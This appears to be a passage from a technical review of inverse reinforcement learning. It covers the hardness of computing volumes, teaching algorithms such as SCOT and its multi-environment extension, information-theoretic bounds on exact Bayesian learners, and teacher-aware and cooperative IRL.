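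*On the Complexity of Computing the Volume of a Polyhedron* (Dyer and Frieze, 1988) shows that computing a polyhedron's volume exactly is as hard as computing the permanent of a matrix. The problem is therefore #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Every known method for such problems takes exponential time in the worst case.

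Computing volume is no easier for the regions that arise in IRL than for polytopes in general, as a simple family of demonstrations shows. Suppose there are $k$ features whose weights are independent and uniform between $-1$ and 1, and each demonstration shows the agent giving up one unit of some feature to gain one unit of another. From each demonstration, a learner can infer only that the gained feature's weight is at least as large as the other's. All $k!$ orderings of the weights are equally likely beforehand, so the surviving fraction of the box is the number of orderings consistent with the demonstrations, divided by $k!$. With three features, if the demonstrations show that the first has at least as much weight as each of the others, two of the six orderings survive and the fraction is one third. In general, computing the fraction requires counting the orderings that extend a given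 partial order, which Graham Brightwell and Peter Winkler proved is #P-hard. Lovász and Simonovits (1993) cite this result in *Random Walks in a Convex Body and an Improved Volume Algorithm* as a strengthening of the original hardness proof.

Randomised algorithms can, however, estimate the volume to any chosen relative accuracy, with high probability, in polynomial time. The first needed a number of steps that grew roughly as the 23rd power of the dimension, and Lovász and Simonovits reduced the exponent to seven. The obvious method, drawing random points in the box and counting those consistent with the demonstrations, is much less reliable, and Brown and Niekum warn that it fails in high dimensions. For example, if demonstrations fix the complete order of ten weights, only about one point in 3.6 million is consistent with them.

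The hardness also depends on the number of features being allowed to grow. When the dimension is fixed, exact volume computation takes polynomial time (see the entry *Volume* in a catalogue of polytope problems). Inference over one or two unknown weights is easy, and in the merging example the Boltzmann posterior for $w$ between 0 and 2 needs only a one-dimensional integral.

Researchers who want an exact posterior usually make the set of candidate rewards finite and small. Hoegerman and Losey note that with discrete rewards the learner can compute the denominator of Bayes' rule. In the random environments of Chan and colleagues, the reward has three unknown numbers with four possible values each, so there are 64 candidates. Each environment has 10 states, 2 actions and 2 possible successors for each action, with a discount factor of 0.99. Solving the Bellman equation by repeated substitution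 reduces the error by at least 1 per cent per sweep, so about 690 sweeps guarantee a thousandfold reduction. Each sweep requires 40 products, so all 64 planning problems together take fewer than two million, which an ordinary computer performs in well under a second.

The same grid has about a million candidates with 10 unknown numbers and about a trillion with 20. A coarser grid keeps the sum manageable but makes it more likely that the true reward lies between grid points, where even an exact learner cannot find it.

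## Theory and simulation: teaching an exact learner with the fewest demonstrations

A teacher who knows the true reward can work out what an elimination learner will conclude from any demonstration, and can plan a lesson accordingly. In the merging example, two scenes left one candidate out of four. When the weights vary continuously, no lesson can do that, because all the rewards in a behavioural equivalence class predict the same behaviour. Brown and Niekum therefore define success by how the learner acts. Their teacher looks for the smallest set of demonstrations after which

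$$\text{Loss}(\theta^*, \hat\theta) = \theta^{*\top}\left(\mu_{\pi^*} - \mu_{\hat\pi}\right) \le \epsilon.$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the learner's estimate, $\hat\pi$ is the optimal policy for that estimate, and $\mu_\pi$ is the expected discounted sum of features under policy $\pi$. The loss is the return the learner gives up, measured by the true reward. Their algorithm aims for a loss of zero.

### From optimal actions to half-spaces

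The inequalities in the previous section compared whole trajectories, but the same reasoning works for single actions. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the expected discounted features from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the demonstrator's policy afterwards. Because the reward is linear, the value of the action is $\theta^\top \mu(s,a)$. A demonstrator who picks $a$ when $b$ was available reveals that

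$$\theta^\top\left(\mu(s,a) - \mu(s,b)\right) \ge 0,$$

which rules out half of the weight space. With four actions per state, each demonstrated action gives three such constraints. The behavioural equivalence class is the region that satisfies the constraints for every optimal action in every state, a result that Brown and Niekum take from *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

They illustrate it with a grid of two rows and three columns. The top left cell ends the episode, the top middle cell is grey, and the others are white. Each cell the agent visits earns $\theta_w$ if it is white and $\theta_g$ if it is grey, with a discount factor of 0.9. The demonstrator heads for the top left cell and avoids the grey one, even from the top right, where this means a detour through the bottom row. The detour is worthwhile if

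$$\theta_w(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^3 + 0.9^4) \ge \theta_w + 0.9\,\theta_g + 0.9^2\,\theta_w,$$

which simplifies to $\theta_g \le 2.539\,\theta_w$. The policy also implies $\theta_w \le 0$, since otherwise the agent would gain by never finishing. There are 15 constraints in all (five non-terminal cells with three rejected actions each), and the other 13 follow from these two. If a white cell costs 1, the policy therefore shows that a grey cell costs at least 2.539, but not how much more.

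A demonstration from the top right cell shows both constraints, but one from the bottom right cell shows only that white cells have a negative reward and that grey is no better than white. Suppose the true reward for a grey cell is $-4$. A learner that has seen only the demonstration from the bottom right might infer $-2$. Starting from the top right, it would then go through the grey cell and get a return of $-5.41$ instead of $-4.10$.

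### Shrinking the uncertainty volume

In *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, Cakmak and Lopes (2012) choose demonstrations by how much they reduce the volume of weights that remain possible. Their algorithm estimates this volume by drawing weight vectors at random from a box and computing the fraction that satisfies every constraint so far. In the six-cell grid, with both weights between $-1$ and 1, this fraction is 12.5 per cent after the demonstration from the bottom right and 4.9 per cent after the one from the top right. For an elimination learner with a uniform prior, the posterior density at the true weights is inversely proportional to this volume, so shrinking the volume is the same as lowering the learner's log loss, measured with density in place of probability.

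Finding the best set of demonstrations would require searching through all combinations, so the algorithm is greedy. At each step it adds the demonstration that removes the most remaining volume. If the policy has ties, several trajectories can follow from one starting state. The algorithm then picks the starting state with the best average result, samples some trajectories from it and keeps the best one.

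Greedy selection of $k$ demonstrations removes at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 per cent, of the volume that the best $k$ demonstrations could remove. This guarantee holds because the removed volume is submodular, which means that a demonstration never removes more if it comes later, since earlier demonstrations may already have eliminated some of the same weights. Suppose the best $k$ demonstrations would together remove a volume $V$. Adding all of them to the greedy set would close the gap between $V$ and the volume removed so far, so at least one of them would close at least $1/k$ of it. Each greedy step does at least as well, so after $k$ steps the gap is at most $(1 - 1/k)^k V$, which is less than $V/e$.

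Cakmak and Lopes state this theorem for the negative of the remaining fraction. Read literally, this would require the greedy set to leave less volume than the best set, which is impossible. The argument holds for the volume removed, but the guarantee is rather weak. For example, if the best three demonstrations leave 10 per cent of the box, the bound for $k = 3$ only ensures that three greedy ones leave no more than about 37 per cent.

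Cakmak and Lopes tested the algorithm in simulation on two small maps with three features each. On one map, the agent walks to a star over two kinds of ground, which carry the same penalty in task 1 and different penalties in task 2. On the other, it can finish at a star or a diamond, which are worth the same in task 3, while the diamond is worth more in task 4. The algorithm taught each of the first two tasks with a single demonstration. The demonstration for task 1 started at the farthest cell from which both routes are equally long. The one for task 2 started at a cell where the extra length of the route with the lower penalty per step just offsets the higher penalty on the short route. Task 3 needed more than one demonstration, because a single walk to the star might only mean that the agent avoids diamonds. The informative starting points are those where the options are almost equally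 good, and Cakmak and Lopes used the same idea as advice in their study of human teachers.

With random starting cells, the learner needed about 16 times as many demonstrations to perform similarly on the first two tasks, and about 8 times as many on the other two. Every demonstration in both conditions followed the optimal policy, so the gain came entirely from the choice of demonstrations. The learner used a gradient-based IRL algorithm, so demonstrations chosen for the volume they eliminate can also help a learner that doesn't work by elimination.

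### Why volume is a poor target

The volume method stops once the remaining volume is below a threshold, but Brown and Niekum point out that the volume corresponding to correct behaviour differs from task to task. In the six-cell grid, the equivalence class fills 4.9 per cent of the box, so with a threshold of 4 per cent the method would never stop. In a task whose class fills a thousandth of the box, the same threshold could stop the method long before the learner had identified the correct behaviour.

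Ties cause a worse problem. If actions $a$ and $b$ are equally good in some state and the demonstrations include both, the two constraints combine into an equation, $\theta^\top(\mu(s,a) - \mu(s,b)) = 0$. The remaining weights then lie on a hyperplane, which has zero volume however much of it is left. Once the method has shown one of the tied actions, showing the other reduces the volume to zero, so the greedy rule shows the other action next and stops. Brown and Niekum give an example grid in which the method reports zero uncertainty although the demonstrations contain no evidence about the relative rewards of red and grey cells.

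Volume is also hard to compute, as the previous section explained, and estimating it by sampling makes the method stop early. When no sampled weight vector satisfies the constraints, the estimated volume is zero and no further demonstration can reduce it.

### Set Cover Optimal Teaching

Brown and Niekum replace the volume with a list of constraints that the demonstrations must reveal. Their algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), starts by finding the optimal policy for the true reward, which is the only planning problem it has to solve. It then computes the feature sums from

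$$\mu(s,a) = \phi(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a) \sum_{a'} \pi^*(a' \mid s')\, \mu(s',a').$$

This resembles the Bellman equation, but the policy is already known, so there is no maximum to take and the equations are linear. Differences between these vectors give the half-spaces that define the equivalence class.

Many of the half-spaces are redundant. To test a constraint $d^\top\theta \ge 0$, SCOT sets it aside and finds the smallest value that $d^\top\theta$ can take while the other constraints hold. This is a linear programme, which computers can solve efficiently. If that value is at least zero, the other constraints imply this one, and SCOT discards it. In the six-cell grid, this step reduces 15 constraints to two.

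SCOT then generates candidate demonstrations by following the optimal policy from each starting state, several times if the policy has ties, and records which of the remaining constraints each candidate reveals. It repeatedly picks the candidate that reveals the most uncovered constraints until it has covered them all. In the six-cell grid, the demonstration from the top right covers them all, so SCOT picks only that one. Ties cause no problems because SCOT treats two opposite half-spaces as two separate constraints, and there is no threshold to tune.

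### How close is the greedy lesson to the shortest?

The set cover problem, choosing the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list, is NP-hard, so no known method always solves it in polynomial time. Bharti, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent*, prove that finding the shortest lesson is also NP-hard for a learner that scores each action by $\theta^\top\phi(s,a)$ and takes the highest-scoring one, without reasoning about the future. An IRL learner faces the same constraints if every episode ends after one action, so the hardness carries over to IRL. Even so, two demonstrations are enough to teach the whole rule in one of their tasks, a game with 15,624 possible boards.

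SCOT must cover every constraint, and its greedy method can need up to $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/m$ times the minimum number of demonstrations, where $m$ is the most constraints that any single candidate reveals. Brown and Niekum state that SCOT is a $(1 - 1/e)$-approximation to this minimum, but that figure applies to the problem of covering as many items as possible with a fixed number of sets. The correct factor grows like the logarithm of $m$, and Bharti and colleagues give a logarithmic guarantee for their own greedy method. For example, suppose there are six constraints, and three candidates reveal constraints 1 to 3, 4 to 6, and 2 to 5. The greedy method takes the third candidate first because it reveals four constraints, and then needs both of the others, although those two would have been enough. If each demonstration is a single move in a grid with four possible moves, $m$ is at most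 3 and the factor is at most 1.83. The factor can be larger for long trajectories.

SCOT can also credit an isolated action with a constraint that a learner couldn't infer from it. Suppose an agent can stop and earn nothing, or go on to a second choice between gaining and losing one unit of some feature. The feature's weight is positive, so the agent goes on and takes the gain. SCOT assigns the same half-space to both choices, a weight of at least zero, so it treats the first choice alone as a sufficient demonstration. But a learner that sees only the first choice can't rule out a negative weight, because an agent with a negative weight would also go on, and would then choose the loss. The problem arises because SCOT computes $\mu$ with the demonstrator's full policy, which the learner doesn't know. Complete trajectories avoid the problem when transitions are deterministic, because they also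 include the second choice.

Similarly, rewards on the edge of the equivalence class can produce ties. If $\theta_g$ is exactly $2.539\,\theta_w$, both routes from the top right are optimal, and a learner that splits ties evenly will cut through the grey cell half the time. This is an exception to Brown and Niekum's claim that a learner loses nothing by adopting any reward in the class that isn't constant across states. Bharti and colleagues avoid such ties by requiring the lesson to leave only weights that make the correct action strictly best.

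### Testing the two methods

Brown and Niekum compared the methods on 20 random grid worlds, each with 81 cells of eight kinds. Each demonstration was a single state and action. The learner was Ramachandran and Amir's Boltzmann learner with a rationality coefficient of 100, which makes it close to an elimination learner. It chose the most likely reward that its random walk found.

| Method | State-action pairs | Policy loss | Wrong actions (%) | Time (seconds) |
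|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 100,000 samples | 5.15 | 1.539 | 31.4 | 568 |
| Volume, 1 million samples | 6.65 | 1.076 | 19.6 | 1,621 |
| Volume, 10 million samples | 8.45 | 0.555 | 18.6 | 10,291 |
| SCOT | 17.16 | 0.001 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| SCOT, keeping redundant constraints | 66.74 | 0.001 | 0.62 | 12.4 |
| Random pairs | 17.70 | 0.015 | 10.1 | 0 |

The volume method chose shorter lessons only because it stopped too soon. More samples helped, but even with 10 million the learner had a policy loss of 0.555, and the method took about 10,000 times as long as SCOT. Ties and poor volume estimates both contributed to this failure. To separate the two, Brown and Niekum ran another test with a policy that had no ties, and the volume method still chose too few demonstrations when there were ten or more features.

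The random baseline is a better test of whether the choice of demonstrations matters, since it used about as many pairs as SCOT. With random demonstrations, the learner chose wrong actions in 10.1 per cent of states, compared with 0.67 per cent under SCOT, but the policy loss was only 0.015. Random optimal actions therefore taught most of what mattered for the return in these grids, and SCOT's advantage lay mainly in decisions where a mistake reduces the return only slightly. The two extra rows show that without the redundancy test, SCOT needed nearly four times as many pairs to teach the same behaviour.

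### A benchmark for learners that ask questions

In active IRL, the learner chooses the states from which demonstrations start. It isn't given the true reward, so it should generally need more demonstrations than if a teacher who knows the reward chose them. Brown and Niekum used this comparison to measure how well several query strategies perform on 100 random grid worlds, each with 100 cells and ten features. Each query returned an optimal trajectory of 20 steps.

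One strategy queries the state where the learner is most uncertain about the demonstrator's action, measured by entropy. Another picks the trajectory that should change the posterior most. A third, from Brown, Yuchen Cui and Niekum's *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), queries the state with the highest value at risk. This is the 95th percentile of how much the learner's preferred action might lose under the rewards in the posterior.

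All the strategies performed similarly for the first few queries. Later, the entropy strategy did no better than random queries, while the value-at-risk strategy came close to SCOT. Entropy can mislead because, as *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, a learner may know the best action in a state and still be unsure of the exact probabilities with which the demonstrator acts there. In an example from *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the entropy strategy's second query is beside a blue cell that the agent can't avoid. The value-at-risk strategy instead queries a yellow cell, where the answer could change what the learner does.

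SCOT gives only an approximate lower bound on the number of queries, because its lesson may be longer than the shortest possible one and it orders demonstrations by how many constraints they reveal, which may not reduce the loss fastest. An active learner could in principle beat it, particularly in the first few steps.

Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019) point out in *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that both SCOT and the volume method fix the whole lesson in advance, without feedback from the learner. Feedback is unnecessary with an elimination learner, because the teacher can compute what the learner believes after every demonstration, but it matters when the learner is less predictable. Kamalaruban and colleagues study a learner that adjusts its weights in small steps, and a teacher that observes the learner's current policy before choosing each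 demonstration. In a simulated driving task, the learner progressed much faster with this teacher than with random demonstrations, even when the teacher didn't know how the learner updated its weights.

### Several environments and several kinds of feedback

SCOT guarantees correct behaviour only in the environment where the demonstrations are given. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, extend it to a set of environments that share one reward. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had already chosen demonstrations across related environments for human learners.

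Suppose every route through a town crosses exactly one bridge. A learner can't discover how the agent values bridges by observing its routes, however many it sees. In a second town, where some routes avoid the bridge, the learner would have to guess whether the agent prefers them. Larian and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose the second environment allows a difference $\phi(\xi) - \phi(\xi')$ between trajectories that is not a linear combination of the differences possible in the first. Then some direction $u$ in weight space is perpendicular to every difference in the first environment but not to every difference in the second. Adding any multiple of $u$ to the true weights changes no comparison in the first environment, but a large enough multiple with the right sign reverses one in the second.

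The reward weights can remain ambiguous even when an environment varies every feature, because the agent makes only a limited set of decisions. The six-cell grid has both grey and white cells, but a learner can infer from its optimal policy only that the penalty for grey is at least 2.539 times the penalty for white. A grid with a longer detour could raise that bound. Larian and colleagues sampled 200 layouts of a six-cell grid and found that optimal demonstrations narrowed the weights to a thin wedge in some layouts and left a much larger region in others. This is consistent with Cao and colleagues' earlier result on observing an agent in two environments.

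The extension also covers three other kinds of feedback. In a comparison, the teacher indicates which of two trajectories is better. In a correction, the teacher improves on a trajectory that the learner proposed. In an emergency stop, the teacher halts the learner, which implies that staying put was better than continuing. If the teacher makes no errors, each of these gives one constraint of the form $\theta^\top(\phi(\xi^+) - \phi(\xi^-)) \ge 0$, where $\xi^+$ is the better trajectory. A demonstration gives many, because the teacher chooses one action over all the alternatives at every step. A ten-step trajectory with four actions per state gives up to 30 constraints.

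This is why demonstrations are the most informative feedback when the teacher can give only a little. Larian and colleagues measured the remaining region in one small grid after 1 to 20 pieces of randomly chosen feedback, averaged over 100 repetitions. Demonstrations left the smallest region for every amount of feedback. Comparisons left a much larger region at first, but one nearly as small after about 15 comparisons. The regions left by corrections and emergency stops levelled off at much larger sizes.

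With unlimited feedback the order changes, and comparisons leave the smallest region, because they can rank two bad trajectories, while demonstrations show only that the best trajectory beats the others. In the six-cell grid, suppose a white cell has a reward of $-1$, a grey cell has a reward of $-4$ and the agent starts at the top right. The route through the grey cell has a return of $-5.41$. Staying on white cells takes at least five cells, but a longer walk of seven has a return of $-5.22$, and one of eight has a return of $-5.70$. A teacher who ranks these three trajectories reveals that the grey cell's reward is between $-4.32$ and $-3.79$, which no demonstration in this grid could show. The extra precision makes no difference to optimal behaviour in the same grid, but it can in a new one where the better routes are blocked.

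The proof that comparisons leave a strictly smaller region assumes that at least one comparison isn't already implied by the other feedback. Larian and colleagues say that comparisons overtake demonstrations as the budget grows, but in their measurements comparisons had not overtaken demonstrations by 20 pieces of feedback.

Their algorithm, Hierarchical SCOT, applies the greedy rule twice, first to pick environments until together they can reveal every constraint on the list, and then to pick pieces of feedback within them. They tested it on two families of 50 environments, holding out ten from each. One family was random grids of 36 cells. In the other, the agent had to reach a goal without stepping in lava. They compared the algorithm with a teacher who gave the same amount of feedback but chose it at random across environments.

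In the random grids, learners taught by Hierarchical SCOT had zero regret in the held-out environments with every kind of feedback, so they earned as much reward as an agent that knew the true reward function. In the lava environments, regret was close to zero. Random teaching left higher regret throughout. Hierarchical SCOT also used slightly fewer environments, for example 4.3 instead of 5.2 when teaching the random grids by demonstration. It was least effective with emergency stops. In a detailed map of the lava environments, average regret was 0.188 with stops and zero with each of the other three kinds of feedback. Under random teaching, though, stops worked better than comparisons in the lava environments, because stops tended to occur just before the agent stepped into lava, while two random trajectories rarely differed in how much lava they touched.

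The held-out regret is good evidence that choosing feedback well helps a learner generalise. It doesn't isolate the benefit of using several environments, because the random teacher also used several and there was no comparison with ordinary SCOT in a single environment. Larian and colleagues also report that Hierarchical SCOT covered every constraint on its list while random teaching covered only a small fraction, but Hierarchical SCOT runs until it has covered them all. As they define it, the list omits duplicates but keeps constraints that others imply, so random teaching's low coverage doesn't necessarily mean that it left much ambiguity.

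### The assumption of error-free demonstrations

All of these half-space methods assume the teacher makes no mistakes. Brown and Niekum prove that the Boltzmann learner obeys the half-space constraints only as $\beta \to \infty$, and Larian and colleagues take the same limit for all four kinds of feedback and leave noisy human feedback to future work. Suppose the demonstrator in the six-cell grid starts from the top right cell and once cuts through the grey cell by mistake. This implies $\theta_g \ge 2.539\,\theta_w$. If the learner also sees the correct route from the top right cell, it concludes that $\theta_g = 2.539\,\theta_w$ and permanently rules out the true ratio of 4. The shortest lessons are especially vulnerable to mistakes because they omit the repeated evidence with which a Boltzmann learner could outweigh one.

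## Theory: when the exact learner is an upper bound, and when it is not

The exact learner is a useful benchmark only if no other learner could learn more from the same demonstrations. This is easy to prove for log loss, but the proof relies on assumptions that fail in many cases where people want to use the benchmark.

### The bound and its proof

Suppose that $\theta$ is a random draw from the prior $P(\theta)$, and that the demonstrator then produces demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$ with probability $P(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)$. The exact learner uses these same two distributions. Another learner, by whatever method, reports a distribution $q(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})$. Its expected log loss averages over both draws:

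$$L(q) = -\sum_{\mathcal{D}} P(\mathcal{D}) \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \log q(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}).$$

Adding and subtracting $\log P(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})$ inside the sum splits the loss in two:

$$L(q) = \sum_{\mathcal{D}} P(\mathcal{D}) \Big[ H\big(P(\cdot \mid \mathcal{D})\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid \mathcal{D}) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid \mathcal{D})\big) \Big].$$

The entropy $H(p) = -\sum p \log p$ measures how uncertain the exact posterior is, and it doesn't depend on $q$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum p \log (p/q)$, measures how far $q$ is from the exact posterior. It is never negative, because $\log x \le x - 1$ implies $\sum p \log(q/p) \le \sum (q - p) \le 0$, with equality only if $q = p$. So no learner has a lower expected log loss than the exact posterior, and the excess loss of any other learner is its expected KL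 divergence from that posterior.

The exact learner's own loss is

$$H(\theta) - I(\theta; \mathcal{D}),$$

where $H(\theta)$ is the entropy of the prior and the mutual information $I(\theta; \mathcal{D})$ is the average amount by which the demonstrations reduce it.

In the merging example, the car's weight on closeness, $w$, is 0, 0.5, 1.5 or 2 with equal probability, so $H(\theta) = \log 4 = 1.386$ nats. If the driver follows the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$, the posterior after one observation of scene 1 has an entropy of 1.167 nats whichever way the car merges. The observation therefore reduces the entropy by 0.219 nats.

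| Learner | Expected log loss after scene 1 |
|---|---|
| Exact posterior for $\beta = 1$ | 1.167 |
| Dividing by the largest term instead of $Z(\theta)$ | 1.171 |
| Dividing by nothing | 1.378 |
| Keeping the prior | 1.386 |
| Exact posterior for $\beta = 5$ | 1.965 |
| Elimination | infinite |

The approximation that Huang and colleagues used loses almost none of the available information here, whereas a learner that leaves out $Z(\theta)$ altogether loses 96 per cent of it. The last two rows are for learners that compute exact posteriors but assume the wrong model of the demonstrator.

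### Acting on the posterior

Log loss measures the quality of a learner's beliefs, but a robot usually has to choose actions too. Ramachandran and Amir prove a corresponding result for decisions, that the best policy for an uncertain learner is the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward. For a fixed policy, the value of a state is a linear function of the rewards, so its average over the posterior equals its value under the posterior mean reward. The optimal policy for the posterior mean reward therefore has the highest expected value in every state. It also has the smallest expected shortfall relative to an agent that knows the true reward, because that agent's return doesn't depend on the learner's choice.

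After observing the car cut in during scene 1, the $\beta = 1$ learner has a posterior that peaks at $w = 0$ but has a mean of 0.504, close to the true 0.5. Suppose it then drives in scene 2, where cutting in gains 0.5 progress but adds 2 to closeness. If it acted on the most probable value, it would cut in, with an expected shortfall of 0.73 under its own posterior. Acting on the mean, it would merge behind, which lowers the expected shortfall to 0.22.

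Ramachandran and Amir state the theorem for every $p$-norm of the shortfalls across states. It holds for $p = 1$, which adds them up, and for any weighted average over starting states, but it can fail for larger $p$. Take two equally probable rewards, $R_1$ and $R_2$, and two states with separate decisions. In the first state, one option loses 1 if $R_2$ is true and the other loses 1.1 if $R_1$ is true. In the second, one option loses 1 if $R_1$ is true and the other loses 1.1 if $R_2$ is true. The policy for the mean reward takes the smaller loss in each state, so it loses 1 in exactly one state whichever reward is true, and its Euclidean ($p = 2$) loss is 1. A policy that chooses the two options that lose only under $R_2$ has a Euclidean loss of 0 if $R_1$ is true and $\sqrt{1 + 1.1^2} = 1.49$ if $R_2$ is true, an average of 0.74. This matters little in practice, because people usually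 care about the sum or average.

The decision result also allows more error in the posterior than the log-loss bound does. Any learner with the right mean reward acts as well as the exact learner, even if the rest of its posterior is badly wrong.

### From a limit on learning to a minimum number of demonstrations

An upper limit on what a learner can get from $n$ demonstrations is also a lower limit on how many it needs. Each observed choice among $k$ actions supplies at most $\log k$ of information about $\theta$, provided that nobody who knows $\theta$ picks the situation. Random transitions add nothing, since their probabilities don't depend on the reward. To bring the expected log loss down to $L$, any learner therefore needs at least

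$$n \ge \frac{H(\theta) - L}{\log k}$$

observed choices. With four equally probable candidates and two options per scene, that is $1.386 / 0.693 = 2$ scenes for certainty.

Scenes 1 and 2 achieve this with an error-free driver when $w$ is 0 or 0.5. When $w$ is 1.5 or 2, the car merges behind both times and the learner still has two candidates, so the average loss is 0.347. A learner that could choose its second scene after watching the first would do better, because once it had seen the car merge behind, it would choose a scene in which drivers with $w = 1.5$ and $w = 2$ behave differently.

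Noise raises the minimum number of looks. At $\beta = 1$, a look at scene 1 supplies at most 0.219 units of information, so reducing the expected loss to 0.1 takes at least six looks. The true number is higher because later looks partly repeat earlier ones. Having more unknown weights also raises the minimum. Narrowing each of ten independent, initially uniform weights to a tenth of its range requires $10 \log 10 \approx 23$ units of information, which takes at least 17 choices among four actions.

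The lower bound that Brown and Niekum propose for active learners concerns one particular reward instead of an average over the prior.

### An average over rewards

The log-loss bound holds on average over the prior, so another learner can beat the exact one for a particular $\theta$. Suppose a learner gives $w = 0.5$ a prior probability of 0.7 and each of the other values 0.1, then updates correctly with $\beta = 1$. If the true value is 0.5, its expected loss after scene 1 is 0.34, compared with 1.28 for the learner with the uniform prior. Averaged over all four values, its loss is 1.56, which is worse than ignoring the scene and keeping the uniform prior.

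In a simulation, the experimenter draws the rewards and can give the learner the same distribution. Nobody knows the distribution of real people's rewards, and a study of one person involves only one $\theta$. An approximate learner that beats the exact one in such a study may have had a more suitable prior, possibly one its designers didn't intend. For example, many algorithms return small weights when there is little evidence, which acts like a prior favouring small weights.

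### When the demonstrator model is wrong

If the demonstrator doesn't follow $P(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)$, the posterior that a learner computes from it is just another $q$ in the proof. The driver in the table has $\beta = 1$. A learner that assumes $\beta = 5$ and makes no computational error has an expected loss of 1.965, which is higher than if it had not watched the driver. The elimination learner's loss is infinite because the driver makes a mistake 19 per cent of the time, and each mistake eliminates the true value.

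When the demonstrator model is wrong, approximation can even reduce the loss. Suppose a crude algorithm for approximating the $\beta = 5$ posterior returns an equal mixture of that posterior and the prior. Its expected loss is 1.194, almost as low as that of the correct posterior. So when an approximate method outperforms exact inference on human data, its errors may be offsetting those of the demonstrator model.

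Assuming too little rationality raises the expected loss less here than assuming too much. If the driver is perfect but the learner assumes $\beta = 1$, the learner's expected loss is 0.913, which is 0.22 higher than the elimination learner's 0.693. Assuming too much rationality raised the expected loss by 0.80.

### When a teacher picks the examples

When a teacher chooses the demonstrations, the exact learner can fail to be an upper bound even if no one makes a mistake. Suppose the car is error-free and the teacher, who knows $w$, may show only one of the two scenes. The learner works by elimination, so the teacher shows the scene that leaves fewer candidate values of $w$. This is scene 2 for $w = 0$, because only a car with $w = 0$ cuts in there, and scene 1 for the other three values.

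Now the learner sees the car cut in during scene 1. A literal learner keeps both 0 and 0.5 as possible values of $w$. A teacher-aware learner infers that $w$ is 0.5, because a teacher with $w = 0$ would have shown scene 2. Averaged over the four values of $w$, the literal learner's loss is 0.520 and the teacher-aware learner's is 0.347. Both are below 0.693, the lowest loss possible after one two-way choice if the scene is picked without knowledge of $w$. The literal learner benefits because the teacher chooses the scene to suit the reward, and the teacher-aware learner also uses that choice as evidence about $w$.

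The theorem still holds, but its likelihood must now be the probability that this teacher shows this scene and this behaviour, and the exact posterior is then the teacher-aware one. Exact literal inference is an upper bound only for learners that ignore why they are seeing a particular example. However, a teacher-aware learner can go wrong if nobody was teaching, like the robot in Milli and Dragan's pavement example.

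Brown and Niekum turn this idea into an algorithm, Bayesian Information-Optimal IRL (BIO-IRL). It multiplies the Boltzmann likelihood by a factor for how informative the demonstrations would be if $\theta$ were the teacher's reward:

$$P(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta) \propto e^{-\lambda \, \mathrm{infoGap}(\mathcal{D}, \theta)} \prod_{(s,a) \in \mathcal{D}} P(a \mid s, \theta).$$

To compute the information gap for a candidate $\theta$, the learner finds the optimal policy for $\theta$ and the half-spaces that define its behavioural equivalence class. It then runs SCOT, the set-cover teaching algorithm, to generate the demonstrations a good teacher of $\theta$ would have shown, and keeps only as many as it received. It scores the received and generated demonstrations by how closely the half-spaces they reveal match those of the equivalence class, using the angles between their normal vectors.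 The gap is the absolute difference between the two scores. The parameter $\lambda$ sets how confident the learner is that the demonstrator is teaching, and at $\lambda = 0$ the method reduces to ordinary Bayesian IRL.

Brown and Niekum give the example of a chain of orange, white and black states, with two actions in each state. Four different policies are consistent with a single demonstration, and the ordinary likelihood is 1 for all of them. BIO-IRL favours the policy for a teacher who likes orange and black equally and prefers both to white. If the teacher had liked black best, the most informative demonstration would have started at the far left and gone all the way to the right, but the learner saw a different demonstration.

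They also simulated a ball-sorting task, in which a ball starts at one of 36 positions on a table and has to reach one of four bins in the corners. Across 50 random reward functions, BIO-IRL needed fewer demonstrations than ordinary Bayesian IRL to learn good policies. But SCOT selected the demonstrations, and BIO-IRL assumes that its teacher uses SCOT. The result therefore shows what a learner gains when its model of the teacher is correct, but not how well BIO-IRL would learn from a human teacher.

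BIO-IRL is also not quite exact teacher-aware inference. The proportionality sign leaves out a constant that depends on $\theta$, since the factors must sum to 1 over all the lessons a teacher of $\theta$ might give. The algorithm, as described, does not compute this constant. The same omission distorts the Boltzmann posterior when a learner leaves out $Z(\theta)$.

The learner in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) keeps no posterior and instead adjusts its parameters by gradient steps. At each step, the teacher picks the most helpful example from a small random batch. An ordinary learner uses only that example, while the teacher-aware learner also compares it with the rest of the batch and moves towards parameters that would explain the teacher's choice. Yuan and colleagues prove that this speeds up learning under mild assumptions, even though the learner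 expects a somewhat random teacher and the real teacher always picks the best example.

If the learner reasons about the teacher, the teacher should take that into account when choosing examples, the learner should allow for this in turn, and so on. Yuan and colleagues stop this regress by having the teacher assume an ordinary learner. Any exact teacher-aware posterior also depends on where the reasoning stops.

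### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

In the examples so far the teacher selects among optimal behaviours, but a teacher may do better by behaving suboptimally. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) treat the interaction as a game between a human, who knows $\theta$, and a robot, which doesn't. Both receive the human's reward, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot to learn. They prove that there is an optimal pair of strategies in which the robot acts on only the current state and its posterior over $\theta$. The robot therefore doesn't need to remember the history, but the correct way to update its posterior depends on the human's strategy.

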